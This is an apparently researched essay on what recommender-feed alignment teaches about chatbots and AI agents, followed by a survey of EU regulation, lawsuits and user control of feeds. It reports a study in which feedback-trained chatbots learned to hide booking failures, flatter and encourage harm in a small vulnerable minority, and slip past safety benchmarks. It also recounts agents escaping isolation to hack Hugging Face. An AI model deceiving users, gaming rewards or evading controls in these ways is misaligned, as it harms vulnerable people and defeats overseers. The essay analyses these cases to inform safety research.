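| A user asks the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Not mentioning the error | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
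| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Later replies, if the user went ahead and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), also learned it.

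None of this required long-term planning. In two of the four situations the model gave only one reply, and in the others the conversation lasted two steps. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase much. The smoking example most resembles the simulated preference shifts in recommenders, because the model's first reply affects what the user does and therefore how the user rates the next reply.

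Having every user of a chatbot therapist reward bad advice would be unrealistic, so the researchers also ran versions in which only some did. Even when these vulnerable users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful desires, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the vulnerable users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without those hints.

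Some simple arithmetic explains why training would produce this behaviour. In the table below, vulnerable users make up 2% of the total (the approval rates are invented):

| What the model does | Approval from ordinary users | Approval from vulnerable users | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 70% | 30% | 69.2% |
| Gives everyone harmful advice | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
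| Gives harmful advice only to vulnerable users | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

A model that can't tell users apart gets the highest average approval by giving everyone good advice. Once it can tell them apart, it gains another 1.2 percentage points on that measure by harming the vulnerable ones. A company that tracked only average approval would see a small improvement. If the company then examined conversations with 50 randomly chosen users, there would be about a 36% chance that none was vulnerable.

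Public tests for sycophancy and toxic language also missed the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of users were vulnerable. These tests don't contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the public tests, so a company could have concluded that the problem was solved.

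The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking example, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather. The filter was worse at spotting this than an outright lie.

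The researchers also let one trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. The researchers interpret this cautiously, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. The researchers wrote the instructions that determined how the simulated users behaved, and they call the setup of the smoking example unrealistic. They respond that the results matter if even a small minority of real people would reward harmful replies, which seems very likely. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on real people's ratings taught models to mislead those people about factual and coding questions. But companies such as OpenAI combine users' ratings with other reward signals, so the study probably exaggerates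 how quickly a commercial chatbot would learn harmful behavior.

This is the clearest case of lessons carrying over from recommenders. Micah Carroll, who led the 2022 simulations of preference shift, was one of the paper's two lead authors. The paper cites those simulations, and the ones by Kasirzadeh and Evans, as evidence that systems which maximise user feedback gain an incentive to influence users. It also notes that retraining on users' real or simulated reactions is already standard for recommenders, and predicts that similar commercial pressures will affect chatbots. But the GPT-4o update suggests that this warning had not changed how the most widely used chatbot was trained.

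### Do chatbots have the same incentives as feeds?

Williams and colleagues give three reasons for a company to train a chatbot on its users' feedback: the feedback is free, more satisfied or engaged users are good for business, and the training lets the chatbot adapt to each person. Platforms have the same reasons to train recommenders on clicks.

Until recently, companies mostly trained chatbots on ratings from paid annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users, however, reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. Training on users' ratings instead makes a chatbot more like a recommender and gives it the information it needs to treat vulnerable people differently.

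Chatbot companies often have a different business model from social media companies. A company that sells flat-price subscriptions, as Netflix does, has less reason than an ad-funded company to keep people using its product for longer, and a chatbot company also has to pay for the computing that each extra hour uses. Advertising would bring a chatbot company's incentives closer to those of a social media company. Even with subscriptions, flattery could increase revenue if people renew because the chatbot makes them feel good.

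Companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or romantic partner, have a stronger incentive to foster attachment because that is what they sell. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out that AI systems can easily supply limitless affection and patience, which most people can't get from other people. This may make some users less lonely. Others may see less of their friends, yet they could still rate the app highly and keep paying for it. The company therefore couldn't use ratings or renewals to distinguish the two groups.

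As with feeds, it is hard to tell whether companion apps make people lonely or lonely people use them more. A company could learn more by offering randomly chosen users a less affectionate version for several months and asking how often they saw other people.

Chatbots could also do more damage than feeds with the same bad objective. A feed can promote a post encouraging someone to stop taking their medication only if somebody has written one, but a chatbot can write the encouragement itself and tailor it to that person's doubts. It also does this in private, where others are less likely to notice. People quickly noticed when GPT-4o became sycophantic because it flattered so many of them. If it had behaved this way only with the most vulnerable 2% of users, most people would not have noticed.

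### Where did the methods come from?

Vendrov and Nixon expected learning from human feedback to be one of the main technical problems that recommenders and advanced AI would share. But the methods they mentioned came from AI safety research. These included Christiano's proposal for reinforcement learning in which people rate only some of what a system does, and "scalable oversight", a similar idea from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They saw recommenders mainly as a place to test such methods.

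Chatbot companies did not need recommenders as a testing ground for long. They had paid annotators at first, and later hundreds of millions of their own users. Vendrov and Nixon predicted fairly well which problems would matter. They expected ordinary language to become an important way for people to tell AI systems what they want, and thought wide deployment would expose bad ideas quickly, as it did with GPT-4o. Their prediction that solutions would come from recommenders was less accurate.

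Some lessons may have carried over without being cited, because engineers take their habits with them when they change companies. OpenAI tests new models on a small group of users before launch, as platforms have long done with new rankings, and may have learned this from them. If so, it also inherited the weakness of short tests, which platforms already knew about.

Researchers besides Carroll have worked on both subjects. David Krueger, who simulated a news site that changed its readers' interests, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who simulated the polarising recommender with Evans, has written another account of how AI could cause a catastrophe gradually. But they probably didn't learn about AI risk from recommenders. Their simulations tested ideas that already existed in AI safety, such as a system tampering with the source of its reward. Recommenders gave them a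 useful concrete example, but that is a smaller contribution than Vendrov and Nixon had hoped for.

### A misspecified objective and unauthorised agents

In 2026, AI agents failed in ways that feeds can't. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated without authorisation and about 700 had joined the attack. METR also found that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the tasks were scored.

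Part of the failure was a misspecified objective. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for taking shortcuts the company had not intended, and that this had reinforced the behaviour. As with clickbait, what the designers measured differed from what they wanted. Some of the test tasks probably also had no legitimate solution.

A better objective would have solved only part of the problem. According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they carried on with the attack because they wrongly concluded that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained it. A recommender's ranking formula could not have speculated about how it was being scored, or worked with hundreds of others to find out.

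OpenAI's response included stronger isolation, closer monitoring of agents' reasoning and stricter requirements for alignment during training. Experience with feeds could help with the training, where somebody has to notice that the reward favours the wrong behaviour, but it offers little help with isolating or monitoring a system that tries to get around its controls. OpenAI's historical example of the reward problem was a game-playing agent that kept collecting targets instead of finishing a boat race.

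### Are recommenders an early part of a larger danger?

Some AI safety writers see recommenders as a small, early case of a danger they expect to grow, which is a stronger claim than that recommenders resemble advanced AI. The objection that feeds don't plan doesn't apply to this view, because these writers think advanced AI could do great damage without any system planning to take over.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways AI could end in catastrophe. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, which slowly leads to disaster. In the second, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence and may eventually cause a sudden breakdown. Engagement-ranked feeds fit the first scenario, while the second is closer to the usual fear of power-seeking agents.

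Christiano explained in the comments on *What failure looks like* how the first story could go wrong without anyone noticing. People might train AI systems to do whatever leads to videos that viewers would rate as acceptable. The systems would avoid obvious harms such as killing people, but the videos could still look fine even if things had gone badly wrong. The simulated booking assistant did something similar on a small scale when it told users their trips were booked.

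Carl Shulman, another AI safety researcher, doubted that this situation would last. He thought that if people had fairly well aligned AI, they would use it to align further systems and would largely reverse things like "Facebook click-maximization manipulation". If they had lost the power to do that, he expected them to soon lose nearly all control over the future.

Shulman's first possibility assumes that people who want to fix a bad system will be able to. Facebook's staff could not extend their fix for false content without Zuckerberg's approval, and better AI would not necessarily have changed his mind. But better AI might help users more directly, for example if everyone had an assistant that read their feed and picked out what they would value. Whether Shulman is right depends partly on whether platforms would give such assistants access to users' feeds.

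Christiano was describing how things might fail rather than predicting that they would. He thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, and he accepted that the period in his first story could be brief.

Kulveit and colleagues develop the idea of a slow catastrophe in much more detail. They use "alignment" for the degree to which any system gives people what they want, and apply the word to economies, cultures and governments as well as AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

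1. These systems serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need people's work and cooperation.
2. If AI replaces people in most of these roles, companies and governments will have less reason to serve them, and people will have less power to object.
3. Where a system already rewards harmful outcomes, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
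4. Failures in one system will worsen failures in the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
5. People could eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently.

The second step is the most important. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to labour. So most of the economy consists of people producing things for other people. If AI did most of the work, most of the income would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what they want.

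Kulveit and colleagues discuss recommenders in their argument about culture. Harmful ideas have always spread, but an idea that destroyed the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such ideas without depending on those communities to survive. Kulveit and colleagues say that recommendation algorithms have already made content increasingly addictive, and they expect more capable AI to find and exploit psychological weaknesses more efficiently. They also think human artists may eventually work mainly for AI audiences, much as people who post on social media already cater to the quirks of its algorithms.

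The comparison with artists has better evidence behind it than the claim about addiction. Polish politicians changed what they posted after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, which is the kind of adaptation Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. But they cite nothing for the claim that algorithms have made content more addictive, so Shah's complaint about weak evidence applies to them as much as to Vendrov and Nixon.

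Feeds also still depend on people, because advertisers pay for human attention. Even if AI wrote every post, a platform would still need human readers. Kulveit and colleagues' worst case requires this dependence to disappear too, for instance because AI systems control most of the spending. Recommenders therefore support the argument's third step, about harmful rewards, but provide almost no evidence for its second.

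One critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), examines the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh. It finds that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is open to doubt because, if wages collapsed, households would buy less from the companies that pay for AI development, and angry voters might elect a government that taxed or restricted AI development.

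Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this. They think AI companies would gain enough influence over politics and public opinion to weaken such a reaction, and that the economy could keep growing by serving AI systems instead of people. People might also fail to react in time because they were getting richer. Someone living comfortably on dividends or a basic income could have little reason to protest, even as their share of economic power shrank towards zero.

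A sceptic could reply that living comfortably without much influence is not a catastrophe, since most people today have very little influence over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues would still count it as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct most of its resources as it chose. That is partly a disagreement about values. The more practical question is whether people would lose political power before they noticed they were losing economic power, and we can't answer that by studying feeds.

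Kulveit and colleagues also conclude that making each AI system do what its designer intends would not be enough. Critics of recommender alignment had said something similar about feeds. On this point, some AI safety researchers have moved closer to the ethics critique.

### Which risks does the analogy fit?

Recommenders are most useful for understanding chatbots that learn from their users' approval. Both adapt to individuals, rely on quick reactions that can differ from what helps people, and can do harm one response at a time. Chatbot companies could borrow methods from platforms, such as Facebook's two-year test of its clickbait terms. OpenAI could run a similar test on a change to ChatGPT's personality and report results separately for users who seem lonely or distressed, since the average would hide harm to a small group.

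The analogy with recommenders fits gradual disempowerment less well. Feeds show how a company can keep pursuing a bad measure and how other people adapt to it. But platforms can still change their rankings, governments can regulate them, and users can leave, so feeds are not an example of people permanently losing control.

Lessons from recommenders apply least well to agents that exceed their authority. Someone who had learned about AI only from recommenders would have known to check whether OpenAI's training rewarded the wrong shortcuts, but would have had no reason to expect hundreds of agents to work together to break into another company.

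## Do regulation, lawsuits and user control work better?

If recommender harms come from companies' incentives and power, political remedies should succeed where better ranking methods fail. A regulator can fine a company for running a harmful feed, a court can make it pay the people it has injured, and users or citizens can take over some of its decisions. The European Union has adopted extensive regulation, but by early November 2026 it had not issued a final decision against any platform over how its feed ranks posts.

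### What does European law require?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Its strictest rules cover very large platforms, which Peers (2026) describes as those that 10% of the EU's population visit every month. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides which platforms qualify and enforces these rules. Its list includes TikTok, X and Meta's platforms.

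Article 34 of the Act requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to users' mental well-being, and to consider how their recommenders contribute to those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of their feed that does not rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will like.

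The companies make the first assessment of their own risks, which gives them a lot of discretion. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok's 2025 risk report deals with "concentrated content", similar videos that break no rules but may harm someone who sees a lot of them. TikTok rated the risk medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them, but those ratings cover a whole category that also includes excessive use and social comparison.

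TikTok's main safeguard is software that avoids recommending a series of similar videos. The company did not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. To justify the "medium" rating, it cited its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the software deals with videos that TikTok has no reason to remove, so the removals don't show that the software works.

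The Commission has since challenged several such assessments and safeguards. These preliminary findings from 2026 concern addictive design and recommendations:

| Date | Platform | What the Commission objected to | Changes it suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen breaks, adapt the recommender |
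| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | The same features | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective screen breaks, make the recommender "less engagement-oriented" |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos about subjects such as sadness and body image | Rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, improve user controls, test the algorithm regularly |

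The November finding deals most directly with ranking. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission explains that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even if the repetition may harm the user. According to *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), a report in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság, an official told Politico that this was the first time the Commission had directly tackled engagement-based recommenders. Another official said the investigation focused on mental health because the evidence was strongest there.

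These findings are preliminary, and the companies can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. The Commission has now accused TikTok five times of breaking EU rules but has not fined it. In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan notes that the case against X, which ended in the first fine under the Act, took about 17 months from preliminary findings to decision. At that pace, decisions in the three cases in the table would come in July 2027, December 2027 and April 2028, before any appeals.

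The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Whether that is enough to deter a company depends on how much a better feed costs and how long the company can put off adopting it. The invented advertising platform discussed earlier earned $60 a day, or $21,900 a year, and the better feed cost it about $445 a year. Its maximum fine would be $1,314, roughly what it would save by keeping the old feed for three years.

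When researchers hid toxic posts on Facebook, time spent there fell by 9.2%. If the better feed instead reduced revenue by the same percentage, the maximum fine would equal less than eight months of lost revenue. The Commission can impose further penalties on a company that ignores a decision, so never complying would cost more than one fine, but a company could still profit by waiting for the decision.

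The cases may also fail in court. Morgan argues that a public authority may punish a company only for breaking a rule clear enough that the company could have known how to comply. Articles 34 and 35 do not mention infinite scroll, autoplay or engagement optimisation. The Commission could have issued guidelines on addictive design, as it did on protecting minors, but it has not.

Morgan therefore sees the finding against Meta mainly as the start of a negotiation, since Meta could promise some design changes and avoid years of litigation. A deal could change feeds sooner than a fine would. But the two sides would negotiate mostly in private, and users would have little say in the outcome, even though elected legislators passed the Act. This weakens the case for regulation as an answer to the legitimacy objection.

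Both companies reject the accusations. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok told Reuters the November findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how its platform works. Meta said the July findings didn't accurately account for its steps to protect teenagers, according to press coverage collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026).

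Even a successful case might cover only part of what recommender alignment researchers care about. The DSA's preamble refers to "serious negative consequences" for a person's well-being when discussing addictive design. On a narrow reading, a feed that merely wastes an hour of someone's evening is legal. Vendrov and Nixon's estimate of a million life years lost annually came from small, common losses of that sort.

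### Can lawsuits change feeds?

A lawsuit makes a company pay for harm after it has happened. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so people who sue over social media tend to blame the product's design. US states have sued TikTok over design features they consider addictive and damaging to children's mental health, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok’s addictive design breaches EU law*.

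In theory, damages can correct a company's incentives without anyone telling its engineers how to rank posts. Suppose the invented platform's old feed seriously injures 1 in 10,000 users each year, a court would award each of them $1 million, and the better feed would prevent all of these injuries. Damages would then average $100 per user per year, while the better feed costs the company about 45 cents per user.

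If 1 in 100 injured people sue and win, the company expects to pay $1 per user and should switch to the better feed. If only 1 in 1,000 do, it expects to pay 10 cents and saves money by keeping the old one.

Perhaps few plaintiffs will win, because it is hard to prove what caused one person's illness. A teenager with an eating disorder may have watched hundreds of videos about dieting, but she may have looked for them because she was already ill. The court has to judge whether she would have been healthier with a different feed. The experiments that found no average effect on life satisfaction would neither defeat nor support her claim.

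Lawsuits can also help by making evidence public, as one did with the internal Meta document on how few people hide like counts unless the company hides them by default. But a company ordered to pay damages can decide for itself what to change. It may add warnings, age checks or parental controls and leave the ranking alone if its lawyers think that would be enough to win the next case.

### How many people choose their own feed?

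User control lets people act without waiting for a regulator or a court, but very few do. An unnamed EU official told Politico that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the non-personalised feed that the DSA requires it to offer, a remark also reported in Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure”*. That is far below the few percent who change their ranking settings on some other platforms.

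In the experiment on X's algorithm, by contrast, about a quarter of the participants were already using the chronological feed. They were not a random sample of X's users, and the two apps are very different. Still, X puts its chronological feed in a tab at the top of the screen, and people are more likely to use an option they see every time they open the app.

The 0.2% figure therefore doesn't show that nearly everyone prefers TikTok's personalised feed. Defaults also influence what people choose, as they did with Meta's hidden like counts. A regulator could learn more by having TikTok make the non-personalised feed the default for a random group of users and count how many switch back.

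A feed that doesn't rely on profiling may not be better. Showing everybody the most-liked videos would satisfy Article 38, but it would still rank by popularity. When the MusicLab experiment ranked songs that way, early luck decided which ones succeeded. Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram exposed people to more content from untrustworthy sources.

A more ambitious form of user control would let other organisations rank what people see. Bluesky already lets people add feeds that other users have built, and a law could make larger platforms do the same. People could then switch recommenders without leaving their friends, the condition that made competition work in Carvalho's simulation. A newspaper, a church or a university could offer its own feed, which would take some power away from the platform.

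But if uptake were as low as on TikTok, 998 of every 1,000 users would keep the company's feed. Users could also choose feeds that are bad for other people, such as ones full of angry posts about immigrants.

How many people use a control also doesn't show whether it works. Isola criticises TikTok for measuring its tools by adoption rather than effect. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks the "not interested" button may not change the feed enough because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time.

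Suppose TikTok scored each video at 10 × P(watching to the end) and subtracted 4 if the user had pressed "Not interested" on a similar one. A user who finds it hard to look away from diet videos might press the button and still have an 80% chance of finishing the next one, which would score 8 − 4 = 4. A travel video that they have a 30% chance of finishing would score 3, so they would still see the diet video first.

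### Could a citizens' panel set the rules?

A panel of ordinary citizens, chosen by lot to resemble the population, could also decide what a feed should promote after hearing evidence and debating it. This comes closer to the democratic authority that Lazar wants than a settings menu does, and the panel could include people who don't use the platform. The panel would need legal powers, though, or the company could ignore its decisions.

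When a commenter suggested such panels to Shah, he replied that they could help but that he had no strong reason to believe they would or wouldn't. His main doubt was about scale, since having people deliberate about every post would be far too expensive. A company would have to train a model to predict the panels' decisions, and he was unsure how easy that would be.

Suppose a panel would demote 1% of posts, and the model predicts the panel's judgement correctly for 95% of those posts and 95% of the rest. Out of 10,000 posts, the model demotes 95 of the 100 that the panel would demote, but it also demotes 495 of the other 9,900. The panel would have left alone more than four in five of the posts that the model demotes.

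This problem is worst if the panel judges individual posts. The panel could instead set a general policy, for example that a reply should count no more than a like, and engineers could apply it without predicting anyone's judgement. But the panel would have to guess the policy's effects.

Shah imagined a feed that favoured content bridging political divides. News and politics almost always divide people, so the feed might stop recommending them and leave the public extremely ignorant. He acknowledged that this was only a story, but a panel would need somebody to run a trial to find out whether it was true.

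### Why can't people just leave?

People may stay on a platform that they would prefer not to exist. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his co-authors found such a "collective trap" among college students, who would need to be paid to leave a platform alone but would themselves pay for everyone to leave, including them. The amounts below are invented, but they show how both can be true:

| Situation | Value to a student |
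|---|---|
| Nobody uses the platform | $0 |
| Everybody uses it | −$20 |
| Everybody else uses it, but this student has left | −$70 |

A student who leaves alone goes from −$20 to −$70, so they would have to be paid at least $50 to leave. If everybody leaves, each student goes from −$20 to $0, so each would pay up to $20 to make that happen. An economist who looked only at the $50 would think the platform made students better off, although each would be better off if nobody used it.

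A better metric of user value can fail to detect the trap. Students surveyed about whether the platform is worth their time can honestly say yes, because their only alternative is to be left out. Better ranking could make the platform more pleasant, but an improvement worth $10 would still leave each student $10 worse off than if nobody used it.

One company reforming also doesn't help much. If Instagram became less absorbing and students moved to TikTok, their friends would have to follow them there. A student who switches to a chronological feed still has to be on the platform.

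A rule that applied to everyone at once, such as a minimum age for all social media or a school phone ban, could remove the trap. Morgan notes that several EU countries were debating minimum ages in 2026. These rules also have drawbacks, because some teenagers may have good reasons to want an account, such as finding other people with a rare illness.

The trap is a better argument for regulating platforms than for regulating ranking, because a messaging service with no recommender could trap people in the same way if all their friends used it. The amount college students would pay is also weak evidence of what older people or small businesses would lose.

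### Do regulators need a measure of a good feed?

The Commission's proposals for TikTok are political remedies, but they do not make recommender alignment unnecessary, because they still involve its central problem of deciding what a feed should optimise for. Recommender alignment researchers might also recommend giving explicit preferences more weight, no longer using viewing time and testing the algorithm regularly. The Commission can back these changes with a fine, but it faces the same technical difficulties.

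Ranking posts without viewing time might make the feed less absorbing. But platforms have used viewing time to detect clickbait, so misleading titles could do better without it. Relying on explicit preferences can also go wrong, as OpenAI found when it trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings.

Regular testing requires something to measure. Isola argues that a safeguard against rabbit holes is effective if it reduces how often, and for how long, users get recommendations that are harmful because of their repetition. This measure is much better than counting removed videos, but reducing the frequency can conflict with reducing the duration.

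Until research shows which patterns of recommendations are worse for users, a regulator has to choose a proxy, as the company did when it chose clicks. Suppose someone who has watched one diet video gets 100 more recommendations. One feed makes every third video a diet video, so the user sees 33 but never two in a row. Another shows 10 in a row and then no more. A limit on long runs favours the first feed, while a limit on the total favours the second. Research might reveal which feed is worse for a person with an eating disorder.

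The company would then have a reason to satisfy the regulator's proxy with as little effort as possible. If the limit were 10 diet videos in every 100, the company could classify some diet videos as fitness videos. An outside auditor could catch this, but would also need a definition of a diet video.

Vague rules leave these choices to somebody else. Under Article 34, TikTok judged for itself how much repetition was acceptable. Morgan wants the Commission to work with civil society and academics on guidelines that explain what "systemic risk" and "effective mitigation" mean. Such guidelines would make the rules fairer to the companies, but they would have to specify measurements to settle a dispute about a feed.

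Courts also need some idea of what a safer feed would be, because American claimants often have to show that a company could have used a safer design. A jury can't compare two feeds without evidence about what each does to people. Lerman wants limits on optimisation, not just better objectives, but also calls for long-term studies that measure people's preferences and well-being separately from their behaviour.

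Facebook's model of which posts were "bad for the world" shows why incentives and measurement are both necessary. A regulator could have pressed the company to accept the drop in visits, but it would have needed the model, or something like it, to check whether Facebook had complied.

### Can a law ban a practice without defining good ranking?

Some rules need much less technical knowledge. A government can ban lead in paint without deciding what colour houses should be. An inspector can check whether autoplay is off by opening the app.

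The EU has already had a success of this kind. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, with a scheme that let people earn vouchers by watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission objected that the company had not assessed the risks before the launch, and TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU that year, without anyone having to work out how it should rank videos.

Bans are most useful for features that a company can remove. Every feed has to put posts in some order, so a company banned from using one kind of ranking has to use another. The effects of a law against personalised feeds for children, for instance, would depend on what replaced them.

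A ban can also fail to achieve its purpose. Instagram and Facebook already have time-management tools, some of them on by default for teenagers, but users can easily dismiss them and they do not meaningfully reduce use, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). A person who wants to ban autoplay to help teenagers sleep needs this kind of evidence about how people use the apps. It isn't needed to oppose autoplay on the grounds that it takes a decision away from the viewer.

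That evidence is easier to collect than a measure of what users value. In TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar*, a Commission spokesperson says that TikTok was the most-used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds in the EU, and that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on it. If TikTok turned off autoplay for a random group of teenagers, researchers could test whether they went to bed earlier or moved to other apps, without deciding which videos were worth watching.
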